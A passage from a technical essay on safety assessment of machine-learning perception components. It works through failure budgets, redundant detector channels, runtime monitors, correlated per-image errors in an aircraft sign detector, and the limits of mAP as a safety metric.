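With p = 1% and β = 10%, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1.1 × 10⁻³, eleven times the independent figure. Nearly all of this total comes from the first term. If the developers improve both detectors tenfold and β stays the same, the joint miss rate falls by a factor of about eleven, rather than the factor of 100 expected under independence. Working on the shared causes would be more useful, for instance by giving one detector a different kind of sensor.

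The same point holds for unequal channels, for which it is easier to write

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) · P(radar misses | camera misses).

The camera detector's budget in the fault tree depends on how often the radar misses pedestrians that the camera has missed. If the radar misses 10% of those pedestrians, rather than the 2% it misses overall, the budget shrinks from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. The engineers can estimate this conditional miss rate only by running both channels on the same encounters.

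### Obstacle detection on driverless freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) shows how much a safety argument can depend on independence. It examines the function that detects people, fallen trees or cars on the line for freight trains that run on ordinary open track with no driver or staff on board. The hazard is that the function signals "no obstacle" when there is one. The paper sets the tolerable rate for this hazard at 10⁻⁷ per hour because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. It also concludes that a single detector relying on machine learning cannot achieve a rate this low.

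Their design has three modules with two channels each. In each module, one channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network, though two differently trained networks would also be possible. The module's voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. If the channels report different distances, it passes on the shorter one. A further voter compares the three modules and triggers an emergency stop unless they all agree. If the voters work, the system misses an obstacle only when all six channels miss it.

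*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the analysis, calculates with a miss probability of 0.04 for each channel and with an obstacle or badly degraded images occurring twice in 24 hours.

| Arrangement | Probability of missing an obstacle | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One module | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
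| Two modules | 0.0016² ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The failure rate for two modules is slightly above the tolerable rate, and the rate for three is almost 300 times below it. Peleska and colleagues assumed the 0.04 figure based on published results, in which the error was at least 0.02 for both techniques, and railway experts considered their estimates plausible. No public collection of railway obstacle images existed at the time, so they tested their method for analysing the network on handwritten digits.

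Peleska and colleagues defend the channels' independence in three ways. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards, wiring and power supplies, so a hardware fault in one should not affect the other. Fog, snow or a sandstorm can blind all the cameras at once, but they expect at least one channel to detect that its images are useless and trigger a stop. For image recognition, they propose using an algorithm to find the pixels that led each channel to its result, then a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets are related. If one channel recognises a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille, they count the channels as independent. If the test finds a relation, the developers have to retrain the network or change its structure.

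That test seems too weak for the conclusion. It shows that the channels succeed for different reasons, but they could still fail for the same reason. For example, a snowdrift in front of a stranded car hides both the wheels and the grille. Counting joint misses would be a more direct check. If the channels are independent, a module should miss about 16 of 10,000 obstacles. This is feasible to test for one module, but the predicted rate for all three together is one miss in 240 million obstacles, which is too low to test.

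Even slight dependence between the modules would also use up the safety margin. At two obstacles a day, the tolerable rate allows the complete system to miss 1.2 obstacles in a million, while one module misses 1,600 in a million. If the other two modules share more than about one in 1,300 of those misses, the system exceeds the tolerable rate. Three camera systems looking at the same track in the same light could well share more than that, so the factor of 300 offers less protection than it appears to. A failure of the last voter alone could also hide an obstacle. Peleska and colleagues acknowledge that extra modules do not reduce this risk, and they assume that developers build the voter to the highest railway integrity level.

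Peleska and colleagues conclude that authorities could already certify driverless freight and metro trains of this design, but not high-speed trains, because reliable evidence on obstacle detection exists only up to 120 km/h. Trains with dangerous cargo would still need a driver on board. The conclusion also depends on using two additional standards, ISO 21448 and ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products. The existing railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. Peleska and colleagues call their quantitative results preliminary, which seems right, because they show what a quantitative safety case could look like but still need numbers from a real detector.

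Car makers can't simply copy the voting rule. For the train, a needless stop only causes a delay, and Peleska and colleagues treat false alarms as an availability issue. In a car, the same stop can cause a rear-end collision, so six channels that can each trigger the brakes would need very low false-alarm rates.

### Runtime monitors in the budget

A monitor checks the learned function while the car is driving and warns the rest of the system when an output may be wrong. The failures that remain are those it misses:

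P(unwarned error) = P(error) · P(monitor misses it | error).

A detector that misses 5 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters can meet a failure budget of 1 in 10,000 if a monitor catches at least 80% of those misses. The system must then react safely to each miss the monitor catches, such as by slowing down, asking the driver to take over or switching to a simpler algorithm that engineers have proved safe.

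The 80% has to refer to the detector's actual errors. A monitor that reads the network's uncertainty, for example, may miss errors the network makes with high confidence, and its threshold may stop working when conditions change. Measuring the catch rate also becomes harder as the detector improves. If a test finds only ten errors and the monitor catches all of them, the developers can claim a catch rate of at least about 74% at 95% confidence.

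Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, put test results and runtime measures into one formula:

P(unsafe) ≤ t · (1 − o − d) + o · (1 − g).

Here t is an upper limit on the failure rate, estimated from tests, and o is the probability that the car uses the function outside the conditions it was built for. The monitor catches at least a share d of the failures inside those conditions, and other checks detect a share g of the uses outside them. As in the contract above, Kläs and colleagues assume that every undetected use outside the intended conditions is a failure. (Strictly, the first bracket should be (1 − o)(1 − d), but in their example the difference is less than one in a million.)

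In the example, a component recognises stop signs on German roads. The probability that it overlooks a sign without giving a warning has to stay below 0.002, with 99.99% confidence. The table lists the highest failure rate that tests may show under this requirement, as further facts are added to the calculation one by one.

| What the developers take into account | Permitted failure rate t |
|---|---|
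| Tests alone | 0.0020 |
| 0.05% of uses fall outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 |
| The monitor catches at least 30% of failures | 0.0021 |
| GPS detects 49.5% of uses outside the intended conditions | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% of test images have a wrong label | 0.0015 |

A monitor caught 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%. Because the sample is small, Kläs and colleagues use 30%, the lower limit at 99.99% confidence. For GPS, they assume that half of the improper uses happen because the car has left Germany, and that the position check catches 99% of these.

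The calculation counts wrong labels at full weight because a wrong label could hide a failure. Kläs and colleagues reject the assumption that labelling errors fall evenly on easy and hard images, since images that confuse people are more likely to confuse the network too. In a test with 100,000 stop-sign images and no runtime measures, the component must overlook fewer than 149 signs if all labels are correct, and fewer than 64 if one label in 1,000 is wrong. The complete calculation starts at 0.0020 and ends at 0.0015. A developer who counts the monitor but leaves out the wrong labels and improper uses would get a limit that is much too high.

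Kläs and colleagues recommend advanced methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs but would not count them towards the target, because measuring g would require a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, which nobody has. GPS detection of border crossings can be counted, since developers can estimate how often crossings happen and how well GPS detects them. Estimating o still relies partly on expert judgement. The stated confidence is also slightly too high for the combined result. If t and d each hold with 99.99% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that both hold is only 99.98%.

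### Were fault trees made for this?

Engineers developed quantitative fault tree analysis for parts that break at random, and the recommended practice in aviation still puts only hardware failures at the bottom of the tree, so a critic can object that a trained network doesn't belong there because it never breaks.

Pai answers that the arithmetic needs only a probability of failure, and a network has one for any given operational profile. He uses the tree only to specify the network's requirement, and the evidence that the network meets it has to come from separate tests on realistic data. Kläs and colleagues add that design mistakes contribute to a system's real failure rate whether or not anyone quantifies them, and that there are developed methods for estimating how often the mistakes left in a learned function take effect.

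This reply works well for a learned function under an OR gate, where the engineers only need its probability of failure. Under an AND gate they also need independence, so much of the objection still applies. Two networks trained on similar images may fail at the same moment, on the same pedestrian, whereas two pumps from the same factory usually wear out at different times. Pai's example has a single channel, so this problem doesn't arise there. The risk of joint failure also makes the restriction in EN 50129 seem sensible, and a developer who wants credit for a second learned channel should have to show how often the two fail together.

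Hardware failure rates tend to stay roughly constant over much of a part's life, whereas a neural network's failure probability changes with its surroundings. Pai suggests setting the budget for a period in which the distribution of inputs is likely to remain stable.

### When there is no detector to receive a budget

The methods above all need a component whose output engineers can check, and an end-to-end driving model doesn't contain one. It is a single network that turns camera images and other sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. It doesn't have to produce a list of pedestrians to compare with labels, so its miss rate has no clear meaning. The fault tree also no longer has separate entries for the camera detector and the planning software that decided how to respond to a pedestrian.

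Developers then have to assign the budget to the driving function as a whole. If the brakes and the computer keep their shares, the model may fail to brake in at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters, which is fifty times stricter than the limit for the camera detector paired with an independent radar. Developers have to count failures of behaviour, such as braking too late, which spares them from working out which missed detections would have led to an accident. Recorded images are not enough for the test because the model's commands change what the camera sees next, so developers need a simulator or a real car.

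Rules for the whole vehicle fit such models fairly well. The UN regulations of June 2026 compare the automated driving system with a competent human driver, and the EU's requirement to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view applies to the car's behaviour. An authority can apply both without knowing how the network works internally. But these rules don't specify how to divide a limit between parts of the network, and there may be no meaningful way to do so.

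Developers can train the model to also output a list of the objects it detects. The list helps them find faults, but its miss rate cannot replace the budget, because the car's path may not depend on the list. The car could report a pedestrian and still drive on, or brake for a pedestrian who is not on the list.

A separate emergency brake with its own sensors is more helpful because it restores the AND gate. If the brake fails to act in 2% of the encounters in which the model fails, the model's budget returns to 10⁻⁴. Any learned detector inside the brake can receive a budget in the usual way. The separate brake recovers some of the benefit that the railway design gets from confining machine learning to perception and leaving the decision to brake to conventional software. The 2% has to hold for the encounters that the model gets wrong, which are probably harder than average. For errors that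 braking can't correct, such as steering into oncoming traffic at the last moment, the model has to meet the full limit by itself.

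## From a budget per encounter to an error rate per image

A failure budget limits how often a detector may miss a sign or pedestrian per encounter, but the detector processes one image at a time, and developers usually measure its errors per image. The budget must therefore be converted into an error rate per image. EASA's guidance leaves this step open, but Pai works through it for one aircraft system. The calculation takes only a few lines of probability theory, but its result depends largely on a false assumption about successive images.

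### A warning system for taxiing aircraft

The system warns pilots when they taxi towards a part of the airport that is closed to them. A neural network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for a no-entry sign, and a simple rule determines from a series of images whether a sign is present. If it is, a controller alerts the crew. The controller can also apply the brakes, which is why the system is called an aircraft emergency braking system, but Pai deals only with the alert. Without the alert, a distracted crew might taxi the wrong way along a one-way taxiway or roll onto a road that crosses their path.

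The safety assessment classes a missing alert as minor because the pilots are still supposed to see the sign and slow down by themselves. The aviation scale described earlier has no number for this class, but Pai adopts the US Federal Aviation Administration's figure for small aeroplanes, 10⁻³ per flight hour. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which covers a similar network, finds that a version for fully autonomous taxiing, without pilots as a backup, could need development assurance level A or B, depending on the aircraft. EASA does not yet accept learned components at either level.

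The fault tree gives missed signs a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight passes two no-entry signs, so the assessment halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai calls the result a limit per taxi operation, but it already accounts for the number of signs, so in practice it is a limit per encounter of one missed sign in 5,000.

The detector gets 12 images in which to find the sign. This number follows from how fast the aircraft moves and how long it takes to stop. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes can slow the aircraft by 6 m/s². The greatest distance at which the detector has to recognise the sign is 85 metres. A rough reconstruction from these values gives a stopping distance of

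15.4 · 3 + 15.4² / (2 · 6) ≈ 46 + 20 = 66 metres.

That leaves 19 metres for detection, which the aircraft covers in about 1.2 seconds. Twelve images in that time is about ten per second. Later images may show the sign more clearly, but by then the pilot can no longer stop before reaching it.

### Six detections out of twelve

The rule confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. Let p be the miss rate per image. If every image has the same p and the misses are independent of one another, the number of misses M follows a binomial distribution:

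P(sign missed) = P(M ≥ 7) = Σ C(12, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed over m = 7 to 12.

C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 · 0.1⁷ · 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the other five terms add only 0.3 × 10⁻⁵. The system would miss one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the budget. The sum reaches the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124, so Pai's requirement of 0.1 leaves a margin.

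So a network that fails on one image in ten could be used in a system that fails on one sign in 5,000. Repeating the calculation with other confirmation thresholds shows that the choice of threshold matters a great deal.

| Detections needed to confirm the sign | Highest miss rate per image that meets the budget |
|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 49% |
| 5 of 12 | 17% |
| 6 of 12 | 12.4% |
| 7 of 12 | 8.3% |
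| 12 of 12 | 0.0017% |

Pai considers thresholds of 5 to 7 detections and reads a range of 8.7% to 17.7% off a graph, slightly above the exact solutions. A threshold of one detection would be the easiest for the network to meet, but a single false detection would then trigger an alert.

### The resulting requirements

Pai writes down ten requirements. Eight of them form four pairs that express the same limit once in misses and once in detections.

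| Subject | Limit on misses | Same limit in detections |
|---|---|---|
| Signs, per taxi operation | Probability of a miss below 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Probability of detection at least 0.9998 |
| Confirmation rule | Reject the sign if at least 7 images are misses | Confirm the sign if at least 6 images are detections |
| Single images | Miss probability at most 0.1 | Detection probability at least 0.9 |
| Share of misses among the 12 images | At most 0.187 | |
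| Generalisation error | At most 0.124 | |
| Test data | Miss rate at most 0.1 | Recall at least 0.9 |

The generalisation error is the share of wrong outputs to expect on new inputs from real operation. Pai proves that, for a yes-or-no output, it equals the failure probability Σ e(x) · p(x) given earlier. Developers cannot measure it directly because they do not know the exact distribution of the inputs, so they estimate it from test data. The gap between the 0.1 required in testing and the 0.124 allowed in service allows for error in that estimate. Pai lets the estimate be off by half the gap, and from this he calculates a sample size of about 26,000 independent images.

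The limit of 0.187 is harder to interpret. Pai describes it as the allowable proportion of misses in each set of 12 images. It is the average number of misses in the binomial model plus one standard deviation, divided by the number of images, or (1.2 + 1.04) / 12. Taken literally, it allows two misses per approach. But in Pai's model, a network that exactly meets the 10% limit misses three or more images in 11% of approaches, and the confirmation rule allows six misses. The 0.187 limit may be useful as a warning sign during testing, but it would make little sense as a condition for every approach.

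### Corrections to an earlier analysis

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), the source of this example, sets a threshold of five detections and uses a Poisson distribution to derive a permitted miss rate of 0.19 per image. Pai considers the justification for these choices weak, although the earlier study acknowledges that a binomial distribution is more precise. A Poisson distribution suits a large number of trials that each have a small chance of a miss, so it is a poor fit for twelve images with a 19% chance each. The binomial sum for these values is 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is twice the budget and happens to match the budget before halving. With a threshold of five, the limit should be about 0.17.

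Pai also corrects the fault tree. The earlier hazard assessment included only one kind of malfunction, an alert without a sign, and the fault tree treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. But an alert can also be missing when all the equipment is working and the network doesn't recognise the sign. Pai therefore divides malfunctions into false alerts and missing alerts, and treats loss of the function separately.

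Pai also counts the confirmation rule as part of the learned component, whereas Dmitriev and colleagues placed it in the braking controller and called it tracking. This choice determines what the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ applies to. With the rule inside the component, the component outputs one decision per sign, and the fault tree uses a probability for that decision. Pai keeps the earlier budgets, so readers can compare the two results directly.

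### Twelve images of the same sign

In the 1.2 seconds between the first image and the last, the aircraft moves from 85 metres to about 66 metres from the sign. The sign grows by less than a third in the image, and the sun and any dirt on the lens stay where they are. A miss in the first image therefore probably makes a miss in the second more likely.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe the same problem in software that tracks vehicles. Such software usually treats a detector's misses as independent, but Motro and Ghosh call detections at nearby moments "highly correlated", because they depend mostly on persistent features of the object and its surroundings. In one of their examples, a laser-based detector loses a distant car for three steps in a row, probably in part because black surfaces absorb the laser light. Suppose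 the software had assigned a 99.9% probability to the car being there. If each miss is an independent event with a probability of 5%, three misses reduce that figure to 11%. If the software allows for a car remaining undetectable for a while, the figure falls only to 87.5%. The car was still there, and the detector found it again at the next step. Allowing for persistent failures improved tracking with all three detectors they tested. This evidence is indirect because none of it comes from airport signs, but there is little reason to think that signs behave differently.

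In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) likewise expect wrong outputs on road signs to depend on one another. They added rain, haze, dirt and other defects to 1,307 series of images taken from cars approaching German traffic signs. To keep the series realistic, they let only motion blur and artificial backlight vary within each series and held the other defects constant.

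In the extreme case, all 12 images succeed or fail together. With a miss rate of 10% per image, the system then misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the budget. The confirmation rule has no effect, because 12 identical answers contain no more information than one.

The real system will lie somewhere between independence and this extreme, and a beta-binomial model gives an idea of how quickly the result deteriorates on the way. In this model every approach has its own miss rate, because it has its own light, weather and dirt. These rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Within one approach the images are independent again. The probability of exactly m misses is

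P(M = m) = C(12, m) · B(a + m, b + 12 − m) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function. The average miss rate is a / (a + b), here 0.1, and the correlation between two images of the same approach is ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1). The correlations in the following table are illustrative, not measured.

| Correlation ρ | Chance of missing another image of the sign after missing one | Signs missed | Multiple of the budget |
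|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.005% | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 0.018% | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 14.5% | 0.22% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.81% | 41 |
| 0.2 | 28% | 2.6% | 130 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 7.3% | 360 |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 500 |

A correlation of only about 0.011 uses up the margin between miss rates of 0.1 and 0.124 per image. A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to see in a plot of the data, but it makes the system miss 11 times as many signs as the budget allows. To meet the budget at a correlation of 0.2, the network would have to reduce its miss rate per image from 10% to about 0.14%. Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. A rule that accepts a single detection as proof of a sign would miss one sign in a trillion if the errors were independent, but at a correlation of 0.2 it misses 2.2 in 10,000, slightly more than the budget allows.

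The beta-binomial model ignores the order of the images, so it cannot describe a detector that briefly loses a sign and then finds it again. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) represents such gaps with a Markov chain, a process that switches at random between two states, here "detected" and "not detected". The user sets the share of time spent in each state and how long a state lasts on average, up to 10 seconds in the experiments. Suppose the aircraft's detector misses 10% of images and a gap lasts three images on average, or 0.3 seconds. The chance that it misses the first seven images is then 0.1 · (2/3)⁶, or 0.9%. That is 44 times the budget, before counting the other ways to get seven misses.

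There was a hint of this problem in the binomial calculation. If the budget were 10⁻⁷ per sign, 2,000 times stricter, the permitted miss rate per image would fall only from 12.4% to about 4%. An engineer should be suspicious that such a large change in the safety target requires the network to be only three times better. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence, and stricter targets rely on that assumption even more.

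### Independence as a tool for specification

Pai concedes that the independence assumption does not hold. The images form a correlated series, and because the network is deterministic and has no memory, its outputs are correlated too. He says he uses the assumption only to write the requirements. Developers must verify the finished component against all ten requirements using dependent data, meaning realistic sequences of images, and may not use the binomial model in that verification.

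Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction". At best, a deterministic component detects every sign, and at worst it fails consistently. Random behaviour lies between the two, so he concludes that a component that verifiably does at least as well as the requirements will also meet the objective. However, the derivation shows only that independent errors at the limit of 10% per image would be acceptable. A detector with clustered errors lies between random behaviour and consistent failure, so it can meet that limit exactly and still miss far too many signs.

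The method still works because its first requirement, that the probability of missing a sign stays below 2 × 10⁻⁴, can be tested directly. Such a test will reveal clustered errors, whatever model produced the other requirements. It has to run the complete component, including the confirmation rule, on many separate approaches and count the signs the component fails to confirm. Recorded video is enough for this, unlike for an end-to-end driving model, because an alert has no effect on the images that led to it.

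A developer who tests only single images has shown almost nothing about the budget. For that, the limit per image would have to guarantee the budget under any pattern of errors, and it is possible to work out how strict it would need to be. Each missed sign uses up at least seven missed images, and an approach contains 12 × p missed images on average, so

P(sign missed) ≤ 12 · p / 7.

At p = 0.1 the bound is 17%. All images failing together is therefore not quite the worst case, because it involves five more misses than are needed to miss a sign. To keep the bound below 2 × 10⁻⁴, the network may miss at most one image in about 8,600. This limit is more than 800 times stricter than the 10% requirement, and few developers would want to meet it when they can test approaches to signs instead.

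The limit per image isn't strictly necessary either. Suppose a network always misses the sign in the five most distant images and always detects it in the remaining seven. The system confirms every sign, but the network's miss rate is 42% per image, so it fails all the requirements that limit the share of missed images (six of the ten). A developer with good results for whole approaches could reasonably ask the authority to relax those requirements.

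The figure of 10% is still useful as a development target, when a team doesn't have thousands of approaches on which to test the next version of the network. The team should then measure the correlation as well. About a thousand approaches are enough to tell a correlation of 0.01 from one of 0.05, far fewer than are needed to confirm the budget. If the correlation is 0.05, a network with a miss rate of 10% isn't worth putting through the large test. The team could improve the network on the approaches where misses cluster, or have it start looking for the sign from further away so that the images differ more.

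Others avoid the problem by choosing a different unit. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), count only the image in which an object first becomes large enough to see, so they can treat the images as independent. This gives a cleaner estimate of the miss rate, but it can't show whether the system would have detected the object in a later image. *The missing link* (2021), on perception in automated cars, bases its safety argument on patterns of errors during a drive, such as missed objects within 20 metres of the car. This is closer to Pai's first requirement because it starts with the kind of failure that can cause harm.

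### False alarms, bad images and other outputs

The derivation covers only approaches to a real no-entry sign, and Pai assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for one, so false alarms can't occur. He acknowledges that leaving them out makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

Suppose the network detects a no-entry sign in 5% of images that don't contain one. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least 6 false detections in 12 images, enough to trigger an alert, is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. An aircraft that taxis for ten minutes goes through 500 separate sets of 12 images, nearly all without a sign, so about one taxi operation in 180 would produce a false alert. With a threshold of five detections, it would be about one in 11. Pilots who get false alerts that often may start to ignore them, and the warning would then no longer help the distracted crews it was meant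 for.

Assuming independence is no safer for false detections. Motro and Ghosh expect most false detections in traffic to come from stationary features of a place, seen from a certain angle. A round red logo on a hangar would then cause false detections in one image after another, and again the next time an aircraft taxis past. *AI Safety* (2025), a paper for a European helicopter conference, connects the performance metrics of a yes-or-no classifier with its failure modes, which is the link EASA asks for. Complete requirements for the braking system would need such a link for false alerts as well as for missed signs.

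Pai further assumes that the camera works, is calibrated and stays firmly mounted, and that the images arrive uncorrupted and in the right order. For blurred, disturbed or otherwise abnormal images, he proposes as future work to divide the permitted generalisation error into two parts:

R = R(robustness) + R(remaining errors).

Suppose the permitted error rate per image is R = 0.124, water on the lens spoils 5% of images, and the network misses the sign in 80% of those. These misses use up 0.04 of the permitted error rate, and the network could still meet the limit by missing at most 8.8% of the clean images. But water stays on the lens for the whole approach, so in 5% of approaches all 12 images are spoiled, and the system misses the sign in 98% of those approaches. It would miss 4.9% of signs because of water alone, about 245 times the budget per sign. Dividing up the error per image makes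 this danger hard to see, so developers would do better to give wet lenses a share of the budget per sign.

The binomial model also requires each output to be either right or wrong. Pai already has to simplify to meet this condition, because a detection counts only if the network both names the sign and draws the box around it correctly, and someone has to decide how accurate the box must be. For a network that distinguishes several signs, he suggests a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. Mistaking a no-entry sign for a stop sign might then have a different limit from missing the sign altogether.

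Before anyone can count misses in a continuous output, such as the distance to the sign, someone has to decide how many metres of error are dangerous. An overestimate of ten metres could leave the pilot too little room to stop, whereas an underestimate of the same size only brings the alert forward by less than a second. Averaging 12 estimates helps if their errors vary from image to image, but not if the camera has slipped by one degree and shifts all the estimates in the same direction.

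## Choosing metrics that reflect danger

Pai's requirements concern one kind of sign on one kind of approach, so almost any miss they cover could matter. Most detectors report many objects at once, most of which pose no danger at any given moment. The scores developers normally use to compare detectors give a distant parked car the same weight as a child in the road, so one detector can score higher than another and still be more dangerous.

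### What the standard scores count

A detector draws a box around each object it reports. To decide whether a box is right, developers compare it with the correct box from the labels. They use the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and a common pass mark is 0.5. A box that passes is a true positive (TP), a box that matches no object is a false positive (FP), and an object without a matching box is a false negative (FN). Two scores follow from these counts:

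precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reports that are right, and recall is one minus the miss rate. Both depend on the detector's cut-off. Average precision (AP) summarises them over all cut-offs. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) defines it as a weighted mean of the precision at successive cut-offs, where each weight is the gain in recall since the previous one:

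AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes of object, and in some versions also over several IoU pass marks.

Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and two detectors process it.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Child in the car's path, 20 metres ahead | missed | found |
| Three adults on the pavement, 70 metres away | all found | two found |
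| False positives | none | two litter bins |
| Precision | 100% | 60% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| AP | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Detector B's boxes, from most to least confident, contain the child, a bin, an adult, the other bin and another adult. Its precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 2/3 and 3/5, and each adds a quarter to recall, so its AP is (1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 4. If both detectors have an AP of 0.9 for cars, A's mAP is 0.83 and B's is 0.73. Yet a car using A runs over the child, while one using B brakes for the child and at worst also reacts to two bins.

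A larger test set would not correct this, because every additional pedestrian on a distant pavement would count as much as the child. A second weakness of AP is that a detector with an excellent score can still miss many objects if the single cut-off used in the car is badly set.

### One figure for three requirements

In January 2025 the British standards body BSI published a worked example of how to apply ISO/PAS 8800. Its author, Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, considers a detector for stop signs. A safety analysis of the vehicle first sets a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. The number of signs on that distance turns this into a limit per sign. The camera's frame rate, the decision software and the stopping distance then lead to three requirements for the detector:

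- It must detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the images in which one is within 80 metres.
- It must not report a stop sign where there is none in more than 1% of images.
- It must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The 1% limit in the second requirement is a charitable reading of the document, which says that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could also mean that false detections in 99% of images are acceptable. Even at 1%, a camera that takes ten images a second could report a false stop sign every ten seconds on average, and the decision software would have to filter out nearly all of them. Hawkins doesn't give the permitted number of missed signs or the number of images the vehicle needs, so readers cannot recalculate the 95%.

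Hawkins gives the development team one requirement in place of the three, an mAP of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs. He chooses mAP because it combines recall, precision and the accuracy of the bounding box. But counterexamples show that a detector can reach an mAP of 0.90 and still fail any one of the three requirements.

A detector that finds the sign in 90% of images and never gives a false alarm has an AP of 0.90. It passes, although it misses twice as many signs as the first requirement allows.

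For the second requirement, a test set might contain 1,000 images with a stop sign and 100 without. Suppose a detector finds every sign but also reports a sign in 10 of the 100 empty images, perhaps because of advertising boards, and gives these false detections higher confidence scores than any real sign. Its AP is still 0.95, although its 10% rate of false detections in empty images is ten times the limit. No confidence cut-off can remove the false detections without also removing all the real signs. AP depends on the ratio of false boxes to true ones, so it can stay high despite frequent false alarms if the test set has few empty images.

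The third requirement is in metres, whereas IoU compares areas in the image. For a sign 0.75 metres wide, a box shifted sideways by 0.25 metres has an IoU of 0.5, so any box that passes is accurate enough from side to side. But a box with half the correct area also has an IoU of 0.5, and if the vehicle judges distance from the size of the box, a sign 80 metres away will appear to be 113 metres away. Keeping the distance error below 1.2 metres at that range would require an IoU of about 0.97.

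Hawkins does say that the developer has to justify the figure by showing that the chosen mAP satisfies all three requirements. For the third, the developer has to calculate distances from the images and show that an IoU too low for the mAP requirement also violates the position requirement. This seems to be the wrong way round. For safety, the developer has to show that every box that passes the IoU test is within 1.2 metres. The check as worded would only show that the IoU test is no stricter than necessary, which is false here because a sideways shift of 0.3 metres is harmless but fails the test at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

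The document illustrates a process, and Hawkins expects a full development to go through many iterations, so it would be unfair to treat 0.90 as a recommendation. But a team that copies the example will have the same gap. It would be simpler to keep the three requirements and measure each at the cut-off the car will use. The team could still use mAP to compare candidate models during training.

### Separate limits for a pedestrian brake

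*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) mostly follows this approach. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs only in a simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car will reach in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects anything that looks unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for objects such as traffic cones. The ODD is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian, no other traffic and speeds of up to 70 km/h. At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the requirements.

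The table gives the results on about 209,000 simulated images that the developers had not used in training.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
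| Series of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The developers also required the position error to be within 50 centimetres, and the largest was 12.8. They limited false positives per image because calculating a false-positive rate requires counting true negatives, and nobody can count all the places in an image where there is no pedestrian.

Borg and colleagues mostly took these limits from earlier work. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and an earlier study inspired the limits on misses and false positives. They checked the 93% in a feasibility study and in system tests, and they checked the four seconds against braking distances. They did not derive any of the limits from a tolerable number of accidents, so meeting them shows that SMIRK performs as well as its developers required, but not how often it would fail to brake.

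In the fourth row, the test is mistakenly looser than the requirement, which is that 99% of series must be good enough. The test allowed 3% to fail, so the result of 2.3% passes the test but violates the requirement. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. The score in the first row is the number of pedestrians found divided by the number of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. The detector's actual recall within 80 metres was 99.9% before the anomaly detector intervened.

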